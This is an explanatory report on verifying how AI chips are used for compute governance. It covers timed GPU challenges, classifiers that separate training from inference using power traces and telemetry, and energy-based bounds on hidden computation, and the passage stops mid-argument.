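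The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, and estimated that an honest run would miss it about 0.5% of the time. They then added one do-nothing instruction to the program's loop, which had 428 instructions. The minimum time rose to 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds past the deadline. They conclude that nobody could insert an instruction without detection, but that margin is less than a quarter of the standard deviation, so it would be safer to say that an inserted instruction would rarely go undetected.

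This result is for a version without one of SAGE's defences, in which the program rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs. With that defence, the program reached only 75% of the GPU's peak speed, because the chip had to keep fetching the changed instructions. Adding an inner loop brought it back to 100%, but a processor took between 8 and 39 minutes to check an answer that the GPU had produced in 12.4 seconds. Even without the defence, recomputing a checksum that the GPU had produced in half a second took 22 seconds on one server and 102 seconds on another. Freivalds' algorithm avoids this recomputation, but it checks only a matrix product, not the program that produced it.

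SAGE also assumes easier conditions than a verifier would face. Its verifying program runs in a protected part of the same machine and knows the GPU's model and clock speed. SAGE aims to protect a machine's owner, or a trusted cloud provider, from remote attackers who can change only software, whereas a verifier of AI chip use would be checking on the owner.

Chipmakers have since put more effort into attestation. NVIDIA supplies attestation software for its GPUs, and *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that attests the application as well as the virtual machine and its H200 GPU. Attesting the application added only about 1% to the attestation time. Attestation can identify a chip and its software, but it doesn't measure how fast the chip computes. Monfared and colleagues also cite practical, low-cost attacks on NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode as a reason to study timing tests that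 don't rely on the chip's own security features.

### Estimating the clock frequency

Timing can give the clock frequency if the verifier knows how many cycles the task takes:

clock frequency = steps × cycles per step ÷ time

The measurements in the preprint *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) can be used to check this idea, although the preprint doesn't do so. *SAGE* explains that each processor block on the A100 handles 64 groups of threads and can start instructions for four groups per cycle. The checksum program runs its 428 instructions 100,000 times for each group, so it needs at least 428 × 100,000 × 64 ÷ 4, or 685 million, cycles. Dividing that by the run time of 0.4941 seconds gives a clock speed of 1.39 GHz. Correcting for the reported utilisation of 99% gives 1.40 GHz, just below the A100's maximum of 1.41 GHz.

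That calculation depends on keeping the whole chip busy. A sequential task, in which every step needs the result of the one before, depends much less on how many arithmetic units are free. According to the preprint, an A100 takes at least four cycles to make the result of a simple instruction available to the next instruction. A chain of 10 billion such instructions therefore takes at least 40 billion cycles. If the answer comes back after 28.4 seconds, the chip ran at an average of at least 1.41 GHz. An uncertainty of 20 milliseconds in the network delay changes this figure by only 0.07%.

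The estimate holds only if the verifier knows which chip did the work, knows the minimum number of cycles per step on that model, and is confident that the operator's software doesn't need fewer. The chain must also have no shortcut. A chain that adds the same number 10 billion times, for example, can be replaced with a single multiplication.

Cryptographers have designed tasks with no known shortcut. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2018) defines a verifiable delay function as one that takes a specified number of sequential steps to compute but has a unique answer that anyone can check quickly. A common method repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large product of two secret primes.

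With n = 77 and a starting value of 2, six squarings modulo n give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of the squarings. Six squarings raise 2 to the power of 64, and Euler's theorem lets them subtract (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 from the exponent, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n is too large for anyone to factor in a reasonable time. A verifier who chose the prime factors could use the shortcut to check answers, while the operator would have to do all the squarings.

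If the verifier doesn't know the primes either, the operator has to supply a proof with the answer. *Efficient verifiable delay functions* (Wesolowski, 2018) introduces a method in which the answer and the proof are each a single number about the size of n, and checking them is very fast.

*How hard are verifiable delay functions?* (2022) formally defines sequentiality. Under its definition, a function is sequential if an adversary who can prepare in advance and then use many processors at once still can't compute it within a stated number of parallel steps. This guarantees a minimum number of steps, but the time each step takes depends on the hardware and software.

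In 1999, Ron Rivest published a puzzle that required roughly 80 trillion squarings and explained that parallel computing could not speed it up. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Bernard Fabrot solved it 15 years earlier than expected, after three and a half years of computation on an ordinary Intel desktop processor. Another team, using a new squaring algorithm on an FPGA, was about to complete a two-month run.

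That is about 1.4 microseconds per squaring for the desktop processor and 66 nanoseconds for the FPGA, which was 21 times as fast. Fabrot's processor has a rated clock speed of 3.4 GHz. If a verifier had measured the cycles per squaring on that processor and then timed the FPGA, the formula would have given a clock speed of about 71 GHz. As Rivest pointed out, the squarings still had to be done one after another, but the time each one took fell much faster than he had predicted.

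Cycle counts can be very stable on a known chip running known software. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measured memory delays on an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours. The typical variation was 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay. These readings came from the GPU's cycle counter, so a verifier would still have to time the task with its own clock.

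A sequential task and a matrix multiplication could together give more information than either alone. If the sequential task showed that an A100 was running at 1.41 GHz, but matrix multiplication reached only 123 trillion operations per second, about half the 247 trillion that Kimpson and colleagues measured, another job might be using the rest of the chip's matrix throughput. This comparison requires the clock speed to be the same in both tests, which isn't certain, because matrix multiplication draws more power and may cause the chip to slow down.

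### Four tests on NVIDIA GPUs

Monfared and colleagues tested four kinds of challenge on GPUs in Google's cloud to see whether response times could reveal that a chip was doing other work, even if neither the chip nor the computer controlling it could be trusted. They ran the hash puzzles and sequential tasks on a T4, an older and smaller data-centre GPU, and the matrix puzzles and memory tests on an H100.

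#### Hash puzzles

To solve a hash puzzle, the chip tries one input after another until it finds one whose hash is below a target. No method is better than guessing, so the average number of attempts depends only on the target. The hash function, Argon2id, needs a megabyte of memory for each thread, which makes the puzzle slow on hardware without plenty of fast memory. Each puzzle includes a new random value so that the operator can't search for solutions in advance.

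Luck makes the time for a single puzzle a poor measure of speed. In 1,000 solutions on the T4, the times followed an exponential distribution, as the theory predicts, so some were several times the average. Past failures don't bring the next success any closer, and the verifier has to combine many solutions. Monfared and colleagues derive a deadline for n solutions:

deadline = χ² ÷ (2 × minimum rate) + n × network delay

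Here χ² comes from a standard statistical table and depends on n and on how often the verifier is willing to reject an honest chip. Suppose the chip must solve at least one puzzle per second and the verifier accepts a 5% risk of rejecting an honest chip. For 20 solutions, χ² is 55.8, so the deadline is 27.9 seconds plus the network delay. A chip running at 70% of the required speed would still pass about half the time. With 1,000 solutions, a chip would need about 95% of the required speed to pass half the time.

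The simpler rule in the main part of the paper requires only that the average time be no longer than the target. A chip running at exactly the minimum speed would fail that rule nearly half the time, so a verifier would want the χ² version. The paper also gives two difficulty settings for the hash puzzles, one success in 2¹³ attempts and one in 2²⁴, which makes it hard to convert the plotted times into a hashing speed.

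#### Sequential delay functions

The sequential tasks use repeated squaring with Wesolowski's proofs. A single chain would leave most of a GPU idle, so Monfared and colleagues ran many independent chains at once, 256 in the main timing test. They measured each difficulty setting 100 times. The results varied far less than those of the hash puzzles, and the time grew almost in proportion to the number of squarings.

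Adding chains increased total throughput until the GPU's general-purpose cores were full, after which extra chains only made the batch take longer. The verifier can control how much of the chip is occupied by setting the number of chains. But a batch large enough to fill the chip doesn't isolate clock frequency, because its speed also depends on how the chains share the cores.

#### Matrix puzzles

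Unlike those two tasks, the matrix puzzles use the tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. The chip generates two matrices, each with 32,768 rows and columns, multiplies them and hashes the product. If the hash is above the target, the chip tries again with new matrices. The verifier has to check only the product whose hash meets the target.

As with the hash puzzles, the time this challenge takes is random. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, the chip needs 1,024 multiplications on average. That many would take an H100 at least 73 seconds, but the actual time can easily be half or twice the average. A fixed number of multiplications would measure speed more precisely, but the verifier would then need a way to check all of them.

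#### Memory residency

The remaining test checks whether a large block of random data is still in the GPU's own memory. The verifier loads the data in advance and later sends a fresh random number at an unpredictable time. The chip must then compute a hash that depends on both the data and the number. An H100 reads its own memory much faster than it can fetch data from the rest of the computer, so moving the data elsewhere delays the answer.

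Monfared and colleagues compared timings when 60 gigabytes of data were loaded into an H100 and when the same data stayed in the host computer's memory. Across 550 measurements, the timings differed by more than 350 milliseconds. The researchers could still tell the two cases apart when they ran the test remotely, and when the chip had accessed the data just beforehand.

The comparison is between storing all the data on the GPU and storing all of it elsewhere. If the delay is proportional to the amount moved, moving a tenth of the data would add about 35 milliseconds, which would be harder to distinguish from changes in network delay. A 60-gigabyte challenge on an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory also leaves up to 20 gigabytes for a smaller model, and passing the test doesn't show whether the chip is computing.

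### Sharing the chip with a language model

To simulate undeclared work, Monfared and colleagues ran language models on the same GPU during the tests. On the T4, a model with 1.1 billion parameters (about 2 gigabytes of memory) slowed the hash puzzles moderately, and one with 7 billion (about 9 gigabytes) slowed them more. For the sequential tasks, they also ran a version of Llama 2 that occupied about 12 gigabytes, and the response times shifted again.

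The slowdown depended on the model's size and which parts of the chip it used. Sequential squaring competes with programs that run on the general-purpose cores, while the matrix puzzles on the H100 slowed most when a model made heavy use of the tensor cores. A verifier looking for hidden AI training would therefore get more relevant evidence from a matrix puzzle. In the memory test, a model with 72 billion parameters didn't fit on the H100 alongside the challenge data, so some of the data moved to the host computer's memory and the answers took visibly longer.

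Monfared and colleagues plot these shifts as distributions but don't give their size in numbers. They also didn't measure false-positive or false-negative rates, or set thresholds for particular hardware. Their results show that other work can affect response times, but not how often a verifier would wrongly accuse an honest operator or miss a dishonest one.

If hidden work slowed a hash puzzle by 20%, a verifier would need roughly 220 solutions to detect the slowdown with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing it. This assumes that network delays are stable and the chip's normal speed is known. The sequential tasks should need fewer tests because their completion times vary less.

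The tests also take resources from legitimate work. Monfared and colleagues measured the costs over 10 minutes while language models ran continuously:

| Test | GPU for timing tests | Power | Memory | Effect on the language model's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | T4 | Clearly higher | Significant | Noticeable slowdown |
| Sequential delay function | T4 | Clearly higher | Significant | Noticeable slowdown |
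| Matrix puzzle | H100 | Clearly higher | Significant | Noticeable slowdown |
| Memory residency | H100 | Negligible increase | Very large by design | Negligible slowdown |

The memory test needs little power because the chip answers only one challenge every minute or so and can work normally in between. However, if a chip sets aside 60 gigabytes for the challenge, the operator can't use that memory for its own models. An operator that needs the whole H100 would have to run its models on more chips or use smaller ones. This drawback doesn't appear when the test model fits in the remaining memory.

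### Fast answers and slow answers

A correct answer before the deadline gives a lower bound on the speed available for the task, provided the verifier is right about the minimum amount of work the task requires. A late answer doesn't limit how fast the chip could be, because the operator may have lowered its clock speed, the chip may have been busy, or the network may have delayed the message.

Distance measurements have the same limitation. Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time "one-sided evidence", because a host can add delay but can't send a message faster than light. A quick reply shows that a machine is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away.

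Timed challenges can provide evidence that a chip is fast, but not that it stays below a speed limit, as a legal cap would require. To establish a chip's maximum speed, a verifier needs other evidence, such as circuit-level tests that raise the clock speed until errors appear.

A fast answer can also put an upper limit on how much other work a chip did during the challenge, but only if the verifier has a reliable figure for the chip's maximum speed. Suppose a chip can do at most 800 trillion matrix operations per second and completes a challenge at 720 trillion. At most 10% of its matrix throughput was then available for other work.

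The limit applies only while the challenge lasts. Running challenges all the time would leave no capacity for the operator's real work, but random spot checks take up less. If hidden work ran 10% of the time, 44 checks at random moments would have a 99% chance of coinciding with it at least once. A check that coincides with hidden work detects it only if the work keeps running during the check and slows the answer enough to notice.

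The memory test is better suited to spot checks, because the challenge data has to be in place before the verifier requests an answer. Monfared and colleagues used random waiting times of 0 to 120 seconds so that the operator couldn't predict the next check. If another program had displaced the data, the chip would have to fetch it from slower memory, and the answer would be late.

### Answers from other chips

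A correct answer on time shows that some hardware did the work, but not that the chip under test did. The operator could have sent the challenge to another machine, or split a large matrix multiplication across several chips. A sequential task can't be split up, but it will finish sooner on a chip that needs less time per step.

Network delay limits the use of another computer to answer the challenge only if the deadline is tight. Ivanov and colleagues suggest setting the allowance for delay below the round-trip time of a message to another computer. SAGE's allowance was 2.3 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so in that time it could travel to a machine 230 kilometres away and back. Real connections are slower, but a machine in the same building could be well within the limit.

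A faster substitute has even more time to spare. An A100 needs at least 226 milliseconds for the matrix multiplication in the earlier example, while an H100 could do it in 71. A deadline based on the A100 would leave an H100 with up to 155 milliseconds for communication, enough for a round trip to another continent. Meeting the deadline would correctly establish a minimum speed for the H100, but it would not provide reliable evidence about the A100.

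When a machine has several GPUs, SAGE checks the most powerful first and keeps control of each one while it checks the rest, so that a faster chip can't help a slower one. A verifier could apply the same principle to a data centre by challenging all the declared chips at once, but chips the operator hadn't declared could still help.

Another approach is to identify the chip that answered. GPU models differ slightly in how they round numbers, and Monfared and colleagues propose mixing these rounding differences into the challenge data. The differences can distinguish one model from another, but not two GPUs of the same model. Monfared and colleagues accept that limitation for their purposes, but it would matter more to a verifier counting an operator's total computing capacity, because an undeclared H100 could answer for a declared one.

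Alpay and Alpay use memory delays instead. Different processor blocks on a GPU take slightly different times to reach each part of its memory, and the pattern reflects the chip's layout. On an H200, the blocks separated into two groups of 66, and reaching the other group's part of the memory system took 31 cycles longer. On a B200, which consists of two pieces of silicon, the blocks separated into two groups of 74, and the extra delay was 30 cycles. A V100 showed no such division.

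These patterns clearly separate the three models. Alpay and Alpay also distinguished individual processor blocks on an RTX 5090 from those on an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but those are different products. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for evidence that timing can distinguish two GPUs of the same model.

Alpay and Alpay suggest combining the fingerprint with network timing, so that a reply has to come from both the right chip and the right area. Using 168 measuring points around the internet, they placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out 11 false locations. They acknowledge that the method works best with cooperative hosts, because an operator with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run the test. A verifier would also need assurance that the delays came from the chip during the challenge and not from an earlier recording.

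## Telling training from other work by its power trace

A timed challenge can show how fast a chip is, but not what it does between challenges. If a rule allows an operator to run finished models but restricts training new ones, a verifier has to tell the two apart. Both use the same arithmetic, but the chip computes, moves data and waits in a different order in each, so its power draw over time also differs.

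### Why training and inference draw power differently

Training repeats a cycle of three steps. In the *forward pass*, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples, and the program measures how wrong they are. In the *backward pass*, the chip calculates the gradients, which describe how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. In the *optimizer update*, the chip uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass.

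The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that a typical layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The parameter update needs very little arithmetic, but the chip has to read and rewrite several numbers for each one. *NOVAK* (2026), a preprint on optimizer design, describes an efficient version that reads four numbers per parameter and writes three.

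Take a model with 8 billion parameters and a batch of 4,096 tokens on an H200. The chip can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move 4.8 trillion bytes per second to or from its memory. The three steps then take at least this long:

- forward pass: 2 × 8 billion × 4,096 ≈ 66 trillion operations, or 66 milliseconds;
- backward pass: twice as many operations, or 133 milliseconds;
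- update: 7 numbers × 4 bytes × 8 billion = 224 billion bytes, or 47 milliseconds.

If the update takes a dozen operations per parameter, the arithmetic units need less than 2 of its 47 milliseconds, even at a twentieth of their peak speed. They spend the rest waiting for memory, so the chip draws less power.

Inference alternates between busy and quiet periods too. During *prefill*, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. During *decode*, it writes its reply one token at a time and has to read its parameters from memory for each token. Reading the 8-billion-parameter model's parameters, at two bytes each, takes at least 3.3 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for 32 simultaneous users takes about 0.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for most of decode, and the chip draws less power than during prefill. *AIMeter* (2025) reports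 a test in which an A800, a variant of the A100, running a 7-billion-parameter model drew nearly 90 watts more at its prefill peak than during decode.

Wang and colleagues recorded 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 405 runs of inference, taking ten power readings per second. During fine-tuning, power rose and fell with the training cycle and dropped sharply whenever the program paused to save a copy of the model. During steady inference, power swung as the work alternated between prefill (processing the prompt) and decode (generating the output), but it never fell to the idle level.

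Training and other work can produce similar power traces. If a server always handles the same number of requests at once, many of them finish together and new ones replace them, so its power can follow a regular cycle, as it does in training. Prefill is hard to distinguish from the forward pass of training because the chip does the same calculations. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and found that in 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range for training. A classifier therefore also needs data on how a chip's activity changes over time.

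### Nine signals from the chip's own telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari built such a classifier from nine NVML readings, taken once per second. The readings cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. They made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips.

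They cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power, its spread, and how closely the power matched its values from a few seconds earlier. A *random forest* then classified each window by combining the results of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features.

The forest classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Windows of only 5 seconds gave almost the same accuracy.

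None of the test windows came from runs used to fit the forest, but other runs of the same programs probably were used. In a separate test on undisguised work, Rahman and Tajdari left out one program at a time, and accuracy averaged 97.6%. That figure is a better guide to how the classifier would perform on an unfamiliar program.

The classifier's accuracy on a new type of chip depended on which chips the fitting data came from. A random forest fitted to one data-centre model was more than 90% accurate on the others. One fitted to a consumer model was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips, which is worse than guessing. When fitted to any eight of the nine models, the classifier was more than 99% accurate on the ninth. Many of the same programs ran on several models, though, so this test measures accuracy on unfamiliar chips better than accuracy on unfamiliar programs.

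### What a 3% false-positive rate means

Suppose a verifier monitors 10,000 chips, 10 of which are secretly training a model, and classifies one window from each. The classifier should flag all 10, plus 306 (3.06%) of the other 9,990. About 1 flag in 32 would be correct.

In Rahman and Tajdari's own data, 97% of the flags were correct, because more than half of the windows came from training. The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common training is:

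| Chips training, out of 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

A very large training run would occupy thousands of chips, so false alarms are less of an obstacle to finding one, but they would be a serious problem for a rule that also covers small runs.

A day contains 2,880 separate 30-second windows, so 9,990 innocent chips would produce about 880,000 false flags per day. Watching each chip for longer might reduce false alarms, depending on what causes them. If every chip had an independent 3% chance of a false flag in each window, the verifier could ignore any chip with fewer than half its windows flagged in an hour, and almost all the false alarms would disappear. But if the errors came from a few programs that always look like training, the chips running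 them would stay flagged all day. Rahman and Tajdari's overall rate doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

A verifier could also require more certainty before flagging a chip, but would then miss more training. With 10 violators, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct. Rahman and Tajdari's data can't confirm a rate that low because they include only 537 runs that weren't training. Even with no errors in 537 runs, the true rate per run could be as high as 0.56% (at 95% confidence). Confirming a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 non-training runs without an error, and those runs would have to be representative of the work data centres really do.

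### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a single signal from outside the chip. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses the changing magnetic field around a current, onto the power cables of one H200. The probe detects only fluctuations faster than 34 Hz, so it misses steady current and can't measure total energy, which a verifier would need to estimate the number of operations.

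They recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples per second. The traces covered training and inference with 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. Their classifier is also a random forest. It first separates AI work from other work, then training from inference. Its 30 features describe the shape of the signal but not its strength, so it can't just learn that training draws more current.

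The classifier was 97% accurate on models that were not used to fit it. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The optimizer update was the most recognisable part of training because it is quieter than the other steps and its fluctuations have a different mix of frequencies.

Nearly all the useful information in the signal was below 20 kHz. Higher frequencies accounted for less than 0.5% of the signal's power during the forward and backward passes, and about 1.5% during the update. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate to 38,000 samples per second, close to that of digital audio, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. A practical monitor could therefore use much cheaper electronics than the experiment did.

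All the inference in these traces is prefill (processing prompts), with no decode (generating replies). Prefill resembles the forward pass of training, which makes part of the test harder. But chips serving a chatbot do both, so the 97% figure doesn't show how the classifier would perform on a real chatbot service.

### Many signals or one independent signal

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
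|---|---|---|
| Signals | Nine NVML readings | Current in the GPU's power cables |
| Who controls the readings | Operator | Verifier |
| Samples per second | 1 | 10 million |
| Length of recording classified | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight chips at once | One H200 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% on new runs | 97% on new models |

The two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier sorted work into training and everything else, while Gargiulo and Kulp's sorted it into training, inference and non-AI work, and the two test sets contained different programs.

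NVML supplies information that the probe can't, such as memory use and data traffic, and it requires no new equipment. At one reading per second, however, it would miss most updates that last 47 milliseconds, and on some chips the power reading covers only part of the time. A cloud provider could use NVML to check its customers, because they normally control only the programs that run on the chips they rent. An outside verifier can't trust an operator's NVML readings in the same way, and Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody has altered the readings.

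The operator could mislead the probe only by changing the work the chips do. But the verifier needs physical access to each chip's power cables, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect it would probably also need continuous on-site monitoring.

The two kinds of evidence could also be checked against each other. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer connected to a smart plug. For ordinary work, the power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for every watt that NVML reported, with a typical error of 38 watts. A cheap outside meter could therefore expose a grossly false power reading. The smart plug also detected work by the computer's main processor, which NVML does not report.

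Detection rates fell sharply in both studies for some kinds of disguised training, but fitting the detectors to disguised examples reversed much of the drop. The disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Hardening a detector in this way can increase false alarms. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The one fitted only to ordinary work misclassified 2.4% of prefill windows as training, while the hardened one misclassified all of them. Kimpson used a much smaller model than they did, at 168 million parameters, and different recording equipment, but a classifier that fails under those changes would need testing on an operator's own workloads before anyone relied on it.

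### Checking for the declared work

Kimpson also tested a detector that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what a chip will do, the verifier records the current during that work, and the detector flags anything that looks different. To reduce false alarms, it raises an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows look different.

In a day of test recordings, the detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Across 10,000 chips, that rate would produce more than 1,100 false alarms per hour. The estimate is very uncertain because the chip spent only half an hour of the declared work on decode and was idle for the rest. The detector raised no false alarms during decode, but with so little data, the true rate for decode could be as high as 6.3 per hour.

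This detector depends on complete recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. The recordings also have to cover several days, because in a separate check, short recordings from one day led to false flags on 29% of decode windows from other days. An operator that serves many models would have to supply recordings for all of them, and Kimpson tested only one model.

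An alarm from this detector means the chip did something undeclared, which might have nothing to do with AI. Even correctly identifying work as training doesn't show that the operator broke a rule. Rahman and Tajdari's training runs include small image classifiers, which no compute threshold would cover, and neither their classifier nor Gargiulo and Kulp's estimates the size of a run. Kimpson's detector also flagged a run that performed every step of training but discarded every update, so no model improved.

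### From single chips to data centres

Rahman and Tajdari used only NVIDIA hardware, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. AI chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have different circuits and report different telemetry, so the classifiers would need new data and new tests.

Neither study covers a whole cluster. Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight GPUs in one machine, while *EasyRider* (2026) describes training on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs working in lockstep. After each round of computing, the GPUs exchange gradients, and power drops while they wait. *EasyRider* reports that large clusters can shed 80% to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) models the cycle as lasting about a second, with 55% to 80% of it spent computing. A single chip doesn't have to exchange gradients with others, so results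 from one chip may understate how visible a large run would be in a power trace.

The studies also don't test a meter on a power supply that many chips share. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that a GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, but its power supply spreads the change over roughly 50 milliseconds before it reaches the facility's wiring. A shared meter would therefore miss most of the fast fluctuations that Gargiulo and Kulp's probe picks up, but it could still detect a one-second cycle.

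A shared meter is better at finding large runs than small ones. Suppose the power draw of each of 10,000 chips varies by 200 watts. If the chips vary independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the total varies by about 200 × √10,000 watts, or 20 kilowatts. One more chip varying by 200 watts would be lost in that noise. But if 1,000 chips raise and lower their power draw together, their combined swing is 200 kilowatts, ten times as large as the noise.

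Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this idea in simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their detector looks for a regular cycle and follows it as its frequency drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings per second and averages each over no more than half a second. When they combined the evidence from a whole day, 3 of 2,000 simulated data centres without a large training run caused a false alarm.

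These rates apply to a real data centre only if its ordinary work resembles the simulation. The researchers simulated inference with their own model, which they have not compared with measurements. Regular cycles from other sources, such as large batches of inference or the chips' own power control, could also cause false alarms. On an A100, power control produced a cycle of about 0.3 to 0.45 Hz. The training signal may weaken as power companies limit how much a data centre's load can swing. Southern Company, a US utility, already sets a 10-megawatt limit on swings between 0.1 and 5 Hz, a range that includes the training cycle. The researchers plan to repeat the test on real multi-GPU training with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

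## How much hidden computing a power reading can rule out

A power trace may show that a chip was training a model, but a verifier enforcing a limit on training compute also needs to know how many operations ran. Every operation uses energy, so the verifier can use an energy reading to put an upper bound on that number. The more the verifier knows about how much energy each operation uses, the tighter the bound can be.

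### From joules to operations

Baker and colleagues propose *compute accounting*, in which a verifier estimates all the computing that took place in a data centre and checks whether the operator's declared work explains nearly all of it. One of their three approaches is to multiply the energy that the chips used by their efficiency:

operations = energy × operations per joule

Suppose an A100 uses 1,000 joules on arithmetic, and the operator declares 500 trillion operations. If each operation uses 2 picojoules, the declared work accounts for all the energy. If each uses 1 picojoule, the chip could have run 1,000 trillion operations, half of them undeclared.

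A reading from a meter outside the chip is not enough to distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show the number format, data or voltage. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation from outside. They also say that memory traffic, temperature and wear, among other things, could affect the chip's efficiency.

Other research confirms that data alone can greatly change a chip's power draw. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Bhalachandra and colleagues, in which an A100 drew 67% more power when it multiplied random matrices than when every entry had a fixed value. It also ran about 4% slower, so each operation used about 74% more energy. In another experiment the paper cites, different data changed an A100's power by nearly 40% without affecting how long the work took,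 so timing the work would not have helped a verifier work out how much energy it used. According to *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), power depends less on the numbers themselves than on how much they change from one row or column to the next.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might have to accept a "menu of options" instead of a single estimate. The same energy reading might correspond to one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was running a finished one. The operator would account for the energy by producing the results of one of the options. The verifier would need to check the menus for different servers together. In a simplified example with two servers, checking each separately would let an operator leave half of its work unaccounted for.

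Listing every possible combination of data and voltage is impractical because both can vary almost continuously. Kimpson and colleagues instead calculate the largest amount of hidden computing consistent with an energy reading.

### The energy limit

The calculation assumes, in the verifier's favour, that the meter is perfect and that some other method has already confirmed that the declared work ran in its declared number format. The declared total covers every operation the chip executed for that work, including those that recompute results.

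Hidden work can only add to the energy used. The verifier therefore raises an alarm only when the reading is higher than the declared work could explain. The highest reading an honest operator could produce is:

highest honest energy = declared operations × highest cost per operation + highest idle energy

Idle energy here means the energy that the chip would use even without doing any arithmetic. The declared work might actually have cost less than the maximum, and the idle power might have been lower. Hidden work could then use the difference without pushing the total above the honest maximum. The largest number of hidden operations is:

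hidden operations = (declared operations × range of declared costs + range of idle energy) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

Each range is the highest possible value minus the lowest.

Suppose an A100 runs for 10 seconds with 1.31 × 10¹⁵ declared 16-bit operations. In the experiments of Kimpson and colleagues, each such operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the declared work could have used anywhere from 1,441 to 2,869 joules, a difference of 1,428 joules. The idle power could vary by 41.2 watts, which adds 412 joules over 10 seconds. Together, these uncertainties leave 1,840 joules that could have gone to hidden operations. At 0.51 picojoules each, the lowest energy Kimpson and colleagues allow for a hidden operation, that is enough for 3.6 × 10¹⁵ hidden operations, or 2.75 times the declared number.

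To compare results for different periods, they divide the number of operations by the number the chip could do in the same period at its published peak speed in the declared format. That number is one *machine*. For an A100 running 16-bit arithmetic, one machine over 10 seconds is 3.12 × 10¹⁵ operations. The declared work in the example is 0.42 machines, and the hidden work is 1.16 machines.

In these units, the energy limit is a straight line:

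H ≤ s × u + k

- H is the hidden work, in machines.
- u is the declared work, in machines. It is also the chip's declared utilisation.
- s is the range of declared costs divided by the lowest cost of a hidden operation.
- k is the range of idle power divided by the power that the chip would need to run hidden operations at one machine's rate, at their lowest cost.

For the A100, s is 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or 2.14. Running 312 trillion operations per second at 0.51 picojoules each takes 159 watts, so k is 41.2 ÷ 159, or 0.26.

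### The capacity limit and the worst case

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. If the declared work amounts to 0.42 machines, it occupies the arithmetic units for at least 42% of the period, which leaves at most 58% for anything else. A faster number format can fit more operations into that time:

H ≤ g × (1 − u)

Here g is the peak speed of the hidden work's number format divided by that of the declared work's format. An A100 runs 8-bit integer operations twice as fast as 16-bit operations, so g is 2 if the declared work is 16-bit and the hidden work uses 8-bit integers. Because g can be greater than 1, H can be more than one machine.

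The hidden work has to satisfy both limits. The energy limit rises with the amount of declared work, because more declared work means more uncertainty about its energy cost. The capacity limit falls, because the declared work leaves less time free. The worst case for the verifier is where the two lines cross:

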